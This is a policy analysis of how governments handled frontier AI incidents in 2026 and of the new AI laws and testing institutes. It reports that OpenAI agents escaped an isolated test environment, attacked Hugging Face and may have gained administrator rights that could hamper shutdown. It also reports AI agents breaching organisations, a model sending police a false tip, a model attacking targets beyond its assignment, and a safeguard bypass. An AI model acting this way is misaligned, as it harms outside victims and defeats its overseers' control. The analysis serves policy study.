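The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. This would make companies pay for some of the risk while they still had the money. It would work only if smaller accidents came first, because there might be no courts after the worst kind of loss of control. Courts would also have to be willing to punish a company for a disaster that did not happen.

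### How two presidents have used these powers

President Biden relied on section 705 in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing certain powerful models, initially those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Companies had to report on their training runs, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The department had begun requiring reports by late January 2024, about three months after Biden signed the order. By comparison, the consumer bureau opened a year after Congress created it.

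The reporting requirement was just as easy to remove. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, before the department had completed a rule for regular reports. In the two-period model, easy repeal favoured early action only because the government repealed a rule after learning that the technology was safe. In this case, the government dropped the requirement because the president had changed, and it lost a source of evidence about the danger.

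Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, relies on consent instead of licensing. It provides for a voluntary 30-day window for early access to AI models and a classified benchmark to assess them.

Ball and Frazier had proposed a similar arrangement a month earlier and explained how existing law could support it. CAISI would test a model for two or three weeks before its general release. If the model could endanger critical systems, CAISI would warn the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body that helps protect them. If the agency's director concluded that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently, the director could use an existing response fund to help local governments, companies and others find and fix their weaknesses.

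Companies would have a motive to take part, because they would not want the public to blame them for an attack they could have warned about. This arrangement would serve two of the six tasks, testing and responding to incidents, without a new law. But it would not let the government stop a release, and companies that were in a hurry or had something to hide could refuse.

In October 2026 Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence in general, not AI beyond human ability. An order signed five days earlier had directed agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence," according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

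The force has 120 days to report, until about February 1, 2027. It will review how companies report breaches and hacks and how the government could respond better with existing authority. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it may also consider whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards. Such a requirement would begin to fill the gap left by the order Trump revoked. The force can only make recommendations. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has criticised it for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

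The Justice Department set up its own task force in a memorandum of October 13, made public on November 5. Its main job is to coordinate investigations and prosecutions, with a focus on misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. It will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation."

Prosecutors may have to notify the task force before they open an AI case, bring charges or settle. This could prevent offices from duplicating work, but the National Law Review warns that it may slow investigations and give defence lawyers another place to argue their case. The task force could make existing law more effective against people who misuse AI, but its mandate does not include checking whether a model is safe to release.

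### The risk of political misuse

Powers broad enough to cover a new technology can also be used for other purposes. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned the act into a general tool for subsidising industries they favour. In 2026 the Trump administration declared domestic petroleum production, refining and logistics essential to national defence (Akin, *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act*, 2026). *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that money under the act went to, among other projects, a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York.

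President George H. W. Bush raised this worry in 1992, when Congress renewed the DPA. He objected that using section 705 to collect data from companies in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who owned and worked in them.

The clearest AI example is a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. He then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which prevented defence contractors from using its models in their military work. That label is intended to keep potential saboteurs out of military systems.

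Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case. The institute had hoped the government would use contracts to make developers more careful, but here officials used them against a developer whose restrictions they considered too strict.

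These cases are a better argument against some powers than others. Section 705 can burden a company or expose its secrets, but it can't shut the company down. A president who controlled chip allocation could ruin one developer and enrich another. Courts can correct abuses, but a developer may lose customers while it waits for a ruling. If a court wrongly suspends a justified order, the dangerous model may be public before an appeal succeeds.

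Giving the government no power over frontier models would avoid this kind of abuse, but officials would be more likely to stretch an old emergency law when a real danger appeared. A law written for AI could state what evidence officials need before they stop a model, give the developer a quick appeal, and require officials to publish their reasons. But the president would probably still appoint the people who judged that evidence.

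## How existing institutions handled the AI incidents of 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's newest models without a law written for AI. It used export controls, and the company took the models offline three days after their release. A month later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible only after the attack was over. Several other breaches came to light months after they happened. These cases are a good test of the claim that existing institutions can manage frontier AI.

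### Mythos Preview and the suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic itself decided to hold back Mythos Preview in April. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), the company gave the model only to selected companies, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their defences first. The White House issued its order on voluntary testing later, on June 2. Anthropic acted responsibly, but it is not clear that any official would have had the power to stop it from putting the model on general sale in the United States.

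On June 9, Anthropic released two successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and has stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 went only to a few Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AISI and several private groups had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

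Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, nevertheless found a way around them and got the model to identify software flaws. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of what followed. David Sacks said that the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

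At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The worldwide shutdown was a side effect of the government's decision to exclude foreigners. A company that could sort its users by nationality could have complied and kept serving Americans, including any American criminal who knew about the bypass. The letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein points out that barring them could keep out researchers needed to fix the problem.

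Commerce used an "is informed" letter, as it had for Nvidia's chips in 2022, but Rozenshtein writes that nobody had used export controls to limit access to an AI model before. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Commerce cited. One concerns military-intelligence uses in listed countries, including Russia and China, although the letter applied to foreigners from every country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

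Neither provision settles whether using a model counts as exporting it. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner can be an export, but someone who sends Fable 5 a question sees only the answer, not the weights. Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could reply that a foreign company might ask a model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, that argument would probably fail, because the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program without its source code as an export, even though the recipient could reconstruct that code.

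Rozenshtein finds the legal theory more plausible, since some of a model's answers might be controlled information. But he notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover such access. The Trump administration had also made its task harder by repealing the Biden-era rule on model weights.

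The suspension ended in a negotiation. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic trained a new safeguard anyway, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring public access the next day. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports Lutnick's announcement that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

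For 18 days, the United States had something close to a licensing system for one model, but no law defining the requirements for approval. The practice soon spread to OpenAI. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI, at the government's request, first offered GPT-5.6 only to partners the administration had approved. The request to OpenAI makes it less likely that officials were simply punishing Anthropic, which was already suing the Pentagon. But Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and a written standard would have made the suspicion of punishment easier to dismiss.

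Anthropic and its partners have since started drafting such a standard for bypasses. It would score each technique on how much new capability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on new capability. The government might have scored it differently, and the draft has no rule for whose score would count in a dispute.

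### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. California sued OpenAI over this and other incidents on November 16. The lawsuit contains the most detailed account of the weeks before the attack, but no court has yet tested its claims.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) summarises the state's version. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert because agents were looking for weaknesses in the test environment. OpenAI took this to be part of the test and let it continue. OpenAI repaired the system after an outage on July 4 and resumed testing three days later. By July 9 the agents were back on the internet. About 1,200 of them used a forum that agents had set up to coordinate, and around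 700 carried out 17,600 actions against Hugging Face by July 16. Hugging Face's security team needed two weeks to repair the damage.

Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company concluded four days later that its agents had probably carried it out. That was 23 days after the first alert. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* emphasises OpenAI's claim that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

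Only OpenAI was in a position to stop the tests in time. A court could have ordered it to, but someone would have had to ask, and the alert was internal. Export controls would have been a poor fit because the agents were running inside an American company and the problem didn't involve foreign customers. A regulator with a right to see such alerts would have had 12 days to ask questions before the attack began, but it might still have accepted the same innocent explanation that OpenAI did.

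The state also alleges that some agents broke into OpenAI's infrastructure and gained administrator rights over critical systems. If true, this weakens the assumption that a developer can always switch off a model that runs on its own servers, because an agent that controls those servers may be able to interfere with the shutdown.

### Breaches that came to light later

Hugging Face could see that it was under attack, but other victims found out much later. On June 18 an AI agent gained access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government received a report of this on September 10, 84 days later. The government could have closed or repaired the portal itself at any time if it had known about the problem.

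Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic announced on July 30 that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that in October Anthropic's models tried to access several government sites, and one sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

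OpenAI disclosed incidents in stages, sometimes after others had found them. Reuters revealed that agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). About two weeks later, the company adopted a new disclosure policy and promised to err on the side of openness. Forlini (2026) covers the first reports under that policy in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*.

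Later in September, OpenAI said its models had unexpectedly interacted with US government sites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. It said the models had seen only public information. On October 16 it disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical," and Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

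The table puts the main cases side by side.

| Case | When it happened | When others learned of it | First official action | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's restricted release | April | April | White House order, June 2 | Anthropic |
| Bypass of Fable 5's safeguards | Model released June 9 | Amazon found it by June 12 | Commerce letter, June 12 | Anthropic; Commerce, for foreign users |
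| Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | September 10 | Parliamentary hearing | The developer; the Australian government, once it knew |
| Anthropic's breaches of three organisations | Tests from April onward | July 30 | FTC subpoena, October | Anthropic |
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 9 to 16 | July 16; OpenAI's role emerged later that month | State and federal inquiries | OpenAI; a court, if asked |
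| Escape during OpenAI training | September 20 | By September 25 | None before OpenAI's own pause | OpenAI; a court, if asked |

OpenAI disclosed the September escape within five days, so the new policy or public attention may have sped up disclosure. But quick disclosure doesn't help with incidents that a company fails to notice, as the two critical cases from October show.

### What the investigators could do

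The FTC had taken early steps to investigate AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The agency confirmed the investigation on September 30, and in October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, notes that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations. It had also questioned OpenAI about its security practices in 2023.

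Under the consumer-protection law the FTC enforces, showing that a company misled the public about its safeguards may be easier than showing that an attack on another AI business was unfair to consumers. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, thinks companies should be liable for what their AI tools do on someone's instructions. That principle works well when a fraudster uses a chatbot, but how it applies to the Hugging Face attack is less clear, because OpenAI says no human directed it.

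California avoids this difficulty by focusing on how OpenAI ran its tests. The state argues that testing dangerous models in a flawed environment created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable risk to the public, and that OpenAI deceived consumers about its precautions. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable," while Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI called it "unprecedented." The June 27 alert could become important evidence on this point, because it is harder to call a danger unforeseeable after a monitoring tool has flagged it.

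California had trouble getting information from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were jointly demanding answers. California then served a subpoena on September 30. OpenAI replied with a 14-page letter. California says the letter covered incidents OpenAI had already disclosed and included none of the requested documents. The state sued 47 days after the subpoena and about four months after the attack. It wants a court to order OpenAI to test its models safely and to pay penalties.

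OpenAI says it has cooperated. Its spokesman, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), said the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He complained that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had found. Other companies' disclosures partly support him, but they may also justify suing more companies.

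Legislators had less direct power. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, as Axios reported, and an Australian parliamentary hearing examined the Medicare case. Legislators can use such inquiries to question executives in public and prepare new laws, but not to halt a test. President Trump, who opposed new rules, said the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to." As of mid-November, those bodies had mainly investigated incidents that were already over.

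### The record on the six tasks

An AI institution has to perform six tasks, and existing institutions performed them best when a model was already on the market. The grades below are judgments based on what each institution did in 2026.

| Task | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing what developers are doing | Officials depended on companies, victims and journalists | Poor |
| Setting standards | Commerce had no published test for suspending or restoring a model | Poor |
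| Testing models | Government testers examined Fable 5 before release and again before its return | Fair |
| Stopping dangerous activity | Commerce got a public model suspended within hours; only OpenAI paused its own internal tests | Good for public models, poor inside companies |
| Responding to incidents | Federal and state investigators acted, but California waited months for details | Fair |
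| Coordinating across borders | Australia waited 84 days; foreign users of Fable 5 lost access without warning | Poor |

The grade for stopping would be lower if Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, because Anthropic could not have recalled it in response to a letter. The grade for testing is also generous, because pre-release tests did not find the technique that led to the suspension. That may mean no one can find every bypass in advance. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to bypasses.

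Officials acted fastest in the case where the danger was most disputed. They suspended Fable 5, a model that had not demonstrably harmed anyone, three days after its launch, while the first state lawsuit over a real attack took about four months. Commerce could suspend a commercial product immediately, but nobody had an equivalent power over an experiment inside a laboratory. This suggests that the government's speed depended on its available powers as much as on the size of the danger, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that officials had the wrong priorities.

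### How much the limited damage proves

Defenders of existing institutions can point out that none of these incidents became a catastrophe. Hugging Face recovered in weeks. OpenAI says its models saw only public information on the Securities and Exchange Commission's site. Sam Altman said in September that the Hugging Face incident was still the most serious his company had seen. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised more isolated test environments and quicker intervention. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes how the company gave four outside evaluators access to its internal systems in November. Investigators, courts and publicity put pressure on the company without any new agency.

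Institutions can take little credit for the mild outcome of the attack on Hugging Face, which no regulator interrupted. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their test was scored. Agents with the same access and a more destructive aim could have done much more harm, and officials would not have learned of it any sooner.

A record without a disaster is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, as it was for the space shuttle. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times. If each incident had the same independent chance of becoming a disaster, 80 incidents without one would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a chance as high as 3.7% (0.963^80 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, another 80 incidents would have a 95% chance of producing at least one disaster. The true chance may be far lower, and better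 safeguards could reduce it further, but more capable agents could raise it.

The more damaging objection is about who controlled the information. California says OpenAI had made only 27 of the 80 incidents public. The case for waiting depends, as in the two-period model, on the government recognising a danger in time. The share of incidents a company discloses doesn't measure the chance of that, because many of the other 53 may have been trivial and a serious attack is more likely to have a victim who notices. Still, OpenAI took months to find or disclose two incidents that it considered critical, and Australia did not know about the access to its health portal for 12 weeks. Anyone who wants to rely on existing institutions has to explain how officials would learn of the next case sooner.

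The lawsuit may provide some of the missing evidence. If the court makes OpenAI hand over its records of all 80 incidents, outsiders could check whether the undisclosed ones were harmless. California asked for details of the incidents in September and had not received them by mid-November.

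## New AI laws and government testing institutes

California spent the autumn of 2026 trying to get OpenAI's incident records. Several new laws aim to make such information routinely available. They give frontier developers duties and leave enforcement to existing governments, usually through a small specialised office. The EU's AI Act is the most demanding, and three US states have passed narrower laws. Britain and the United States also have testing institutes, which depend on companies' consent.

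### What the EU requires of developers

The Act's basic duties apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate language, images or video. Stricter duties begin at 10^25 FLOP, where the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a developer can contest this presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not justify it.

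All providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers these developers must address, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

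A voluntary code of practice explains what these duties mean. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Companies that don't sign can expect more questions from the Commission.

The code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, starting when it learns that its model was involved. On July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, so it would have had until July 25 to report it. The deadline would not have helped during the 23 days between the first internal alert and that discovery.

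### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office can first demand documents and information. If the answers are inadequate, or if a panel of 60 independent experts warns of a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model or appoint outsiders to do so.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can demand the source code, the weights, access to the servers that run the model and every level of access that the developer gives its own staff. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would show what the evaluators were doing. The AI Office would not need the developer's invitation to evaluate a model, whereas METR was invited by Anthropic.

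If an evaluation finds a serious problem, the office can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also accept a developer's promises and make them legally binding. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act.

Fines take longer because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 of the Act sets the same 3% maximum for companies that refuse information or access, though Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for them.

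Christoph estimates that a 3% fine would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. But the percentage applies to the previous year's turnover, which favours fast-growing companies. If a developer's revenue triples in a year, the largest possible fine is about 1% of its current revenue.

### The first months of enforcement

The office sent its first requests for information in August 2026, within weeks of gaining its powers. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates them to August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29.

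One set of questions went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models. It covered security, outside evaluations, and how companies monitor models already on the market. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

It is not entirely clear how binding these requests were. They were titled "Simple request for information," and Mondaq says companies need not answer a simple request about an AI system. For general-purpose models, however, it describes the requests as legally binding and says a company that ignores one risks the full fine. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had also told a member of the European Parliament that answering would become mandatory in August.

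The attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents were the office's first hard case. Both companies told the Commission about their incidents before the public learned of them, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* reports that a trade group for small technology companies still complained that Europe had responded to the first autonomous intrusion with "silence." At the time, the Commission could not compel either company to answer questions.

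By October it was investigating both, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Among other things, the office asked whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. The expert panel held a special meeting on October 9 about loss of control and AI that improves itself. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

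The investigation may fail because of one exemption. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers argue that this exemption covers the companies' tests. The Commission could reply that another article requires developers to reduce systemic risks from the "development" of their models as well as from their use.

The dispute is partly about whether a developer owes these duties for an experimental model it has never sold. OpenAI's agents were running on such models when they attacked Hugging Face. If the exemption covers these models, the most demanding AI law in force has the same gap as the older American powers, which applied to products but not to companies' internal experiments.

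Even if the Commission wins that argument, a penalty could take years. It opened a case against the social network X under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023 and issued its first fine two years later. The AI Office has one advantage over Europe's privacy regulators, because the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models directly and does not depend on a national authority that may be short of staff or reluctant to act.

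### The American state laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only the most serious risks from the largest developers. Both require these developers to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capability levels to the safeguards the developer will apply. The table compares the two laws as they apply to large developers.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
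|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Training compute | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| Company revenue | Above $500 million a year | Above $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; register with the state |
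| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could check whether a company follows its framework, which outsiders can't determine by reading the framework. Two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with who could do this kind of work.

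SB 53's penalties are small by European standards. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined $600 million under the AI Act, but only $1 million for one violation of SB 53. No developer of this size would change its plans to save $1 million, though it could be fined for more than one violation, and publicity may hurt it more than the fine.

SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Deceiving the developer to evade monitoring also counts, but only if the model does it outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and it shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether it had to be reported would probably have depended on the deception clause, and whether that clause applied could be disputed for months.

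SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their own models, which the AI Act may miss. Large developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this use, normally every three months. Officials can therefore learn about a dangerous model before any customer uses it. However, the assessments are the developer's own, and the law gives officials no right to test the model.

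A bill that New York legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law dropped that ban and reduced the penalties.

### The federal attempt to override them

The Trump administration wants to replace state AI laws with a national policy. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also ordered the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them.

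A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order did not suspend any. To block one, the administration needs an act of Congress or a court ruling, for example that the law violates free speech or interferes with trade between states. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a temporary ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, but Congress had not done so by the November elections.

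Supporters of a national rule argue that a model sold in every state would otherwise have to meet up to 50 sets of requirements. New York weakened that argument by bringing its final law close to California's SB 53. SB 53 also lets California accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

If Congress overrode these laws without replacing them, the states would lose their newest source of information about frontier models. A deal that replaced state laws with federal safety duties would be easier to defend, though Trump would have to sign it.

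### How AISI and CAISI get access

Government testers in Britain and the United States get access to AI models by agreement with the companies that make them. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, access to new models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since made similar agreements, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. OpenAI has called on Congress to make such tests compulsory.

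Companies have reasons to cooperate with government testers. The testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and a developer would rather learn about a dangerous flaw from an official than from an attacker. But a company can withhold a model, shorten the test or limit what the testers see. A tester that publishes embarrassing results also risks getting less access next time.

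AISI's tests in 2026 produced some of the clearest public evidence about what frontier models can do. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises. In three of ten attempts, it also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which no earlier model had done. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-guarded company. But it gave outsiders independent evidence in support of Anthropic's decision to restrict the model.

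The results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were more worrying in one respect, because the model acted without being asked. In 29.2% of simulated runs, it attacked targets outside its assignment through their software suppliers, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. AISI had tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so these figures describe the underlying model, not the product customers received.

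AISI published the Astra results on September 28, which was 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. AISI had tested Astra before release, so OpenAI could have acted on the findings sooner, but the public could not. AISI has no power to delay a release. If it finds a problem before launch, it can only advise the developer to fix it, warn ministers, or publish what it found.

CAISI has no such power either, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which does have some. Its tests of Fable 5's safeguards mattered because the department could decide whether to keep the export controls in place. A testing institute that can't give orders may therefore gain influence by working closely with an agency that can act. That closeness also makes it important to know how officials reach their judgments.

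The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the June 2026 order because the director of the National Security Agency helps set a classified standard for cyber capability and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. The essay proposes independent assessment by federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres do not depend on AI companies for money and already have secure facilities and defence contracts, but another round of review would use up part of a window of at most 30 days.

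### Small offices and very large companies

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in the spring of 2026, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the EU then added 38 people to monitor AI companies. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

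Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI teams together had about 26,000 staff in July 2026, or roughly 650 for each of the 40 officials in the EU's original safety unit. The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because checking a model takes fewer people than building and selling one. If the 40 officials were divided equally among ten frontier developers, each developer would have four. That might be enough to read a company's reports, but hardly enough to investigate 80 incidents at one developer while testing new models from the others.

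The funding gap is wider. AISI has reported funding of about £66 million a year, and Congress allotted CAISI up to $10 million for 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year, mostly in data centres. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of CAISI's annual allotment in about seven minutes and AISI's annual funding in about an hour.

More money would help institutes with testing, since they have to pay for computing power and compete for engineers. It would help less with finding out what developers are doing. A whistleblower can alert a regulator to an incident at little cost, and the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for employees of AI companies. If an employee had recognised the importance of the June 27 alert at OpenAI, a tip might have brought it to officials' attention before the attack.

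### Information before control

These laws and institutes mainly help governments see what developers are doing. The EU can demand internal documents, California receives regular risk summaries, and New York will soon require incident reports within 72 hours. They also improve the response to incidents if the developer notices the incident and the law's definition covers it.

The EU has strong testing powers on paper, because its AI Office can demand access to models, while testing in Britain and the United States depends on developers' goodwill. Companies still set most of the standards themselves. A law that makes a developer follow its own framework gives the developer a reason to promise little, although the EU's code limits this by specifying what a framework must contain.

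The EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea belong to a network of government testers that is developing shared methods, but the network cannot require a country to share an alert about a dangerous model. Christoph points out that other regulators could build on European findings if the EU's reports are useful enough.

Existing institutions are weakest at stopping a dangerous model. The state laws punish a company for failing to disclose or for breaking its own rules, but they do not let officials halt a release because the model is dangerous. The EU can remove a model from its own market, but this would not stop a developer in California from using the model internally or selling it in the United States.

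Supporters of disclosure reply that governments need information before they can write good rules. If a legislature banned "unreasonably dangerous" models today, it would have to let officials decide what that meant when they had seen little of the evidence. Disclosure laws are also easier to pass because they cost companies relatively little, and lawmakers can learn from the reports which dangers require stronger powers.

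The history of medicine supports part of this argument. In 1906 Congress banned false labels on medicines and required labels to name certain dangerous ingredients, including alcohol and opium. Three decades later, that law let the FDA seize the elixir.

But the same history shows that starting with disclosure is dangerous without a plan for the next step. Congress took 32 years to move from requiring labels to requiring safety tests, and it acted only after the elixir deaths. Even if legislators moved ten times as fast on AI, the time horizons of the best models would double more than nine times at the recent rate before they passed stronger rules.

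## A national agency that approves or stops AI models

Drug regulation took three decades to move from requiring labels to requiring safety tests. A licensing agency would let lawmakers avoid a similar delay with AI. Under licensing, an activity may not begin until a public authority approves it. A developer would have to show that its model was safe enough, rather than officials having to prove that it was dangerous.

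In May 2023, Sam Altman proposed to the US Senate a new agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of developers that broke its safety standards. That July, Markus Anderljung and more than 20 colleagues, some of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, set out a theoretical case for the idea in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model after release, and that models can spread quickly. They presented licensing as one possible way to enforce safety standards.

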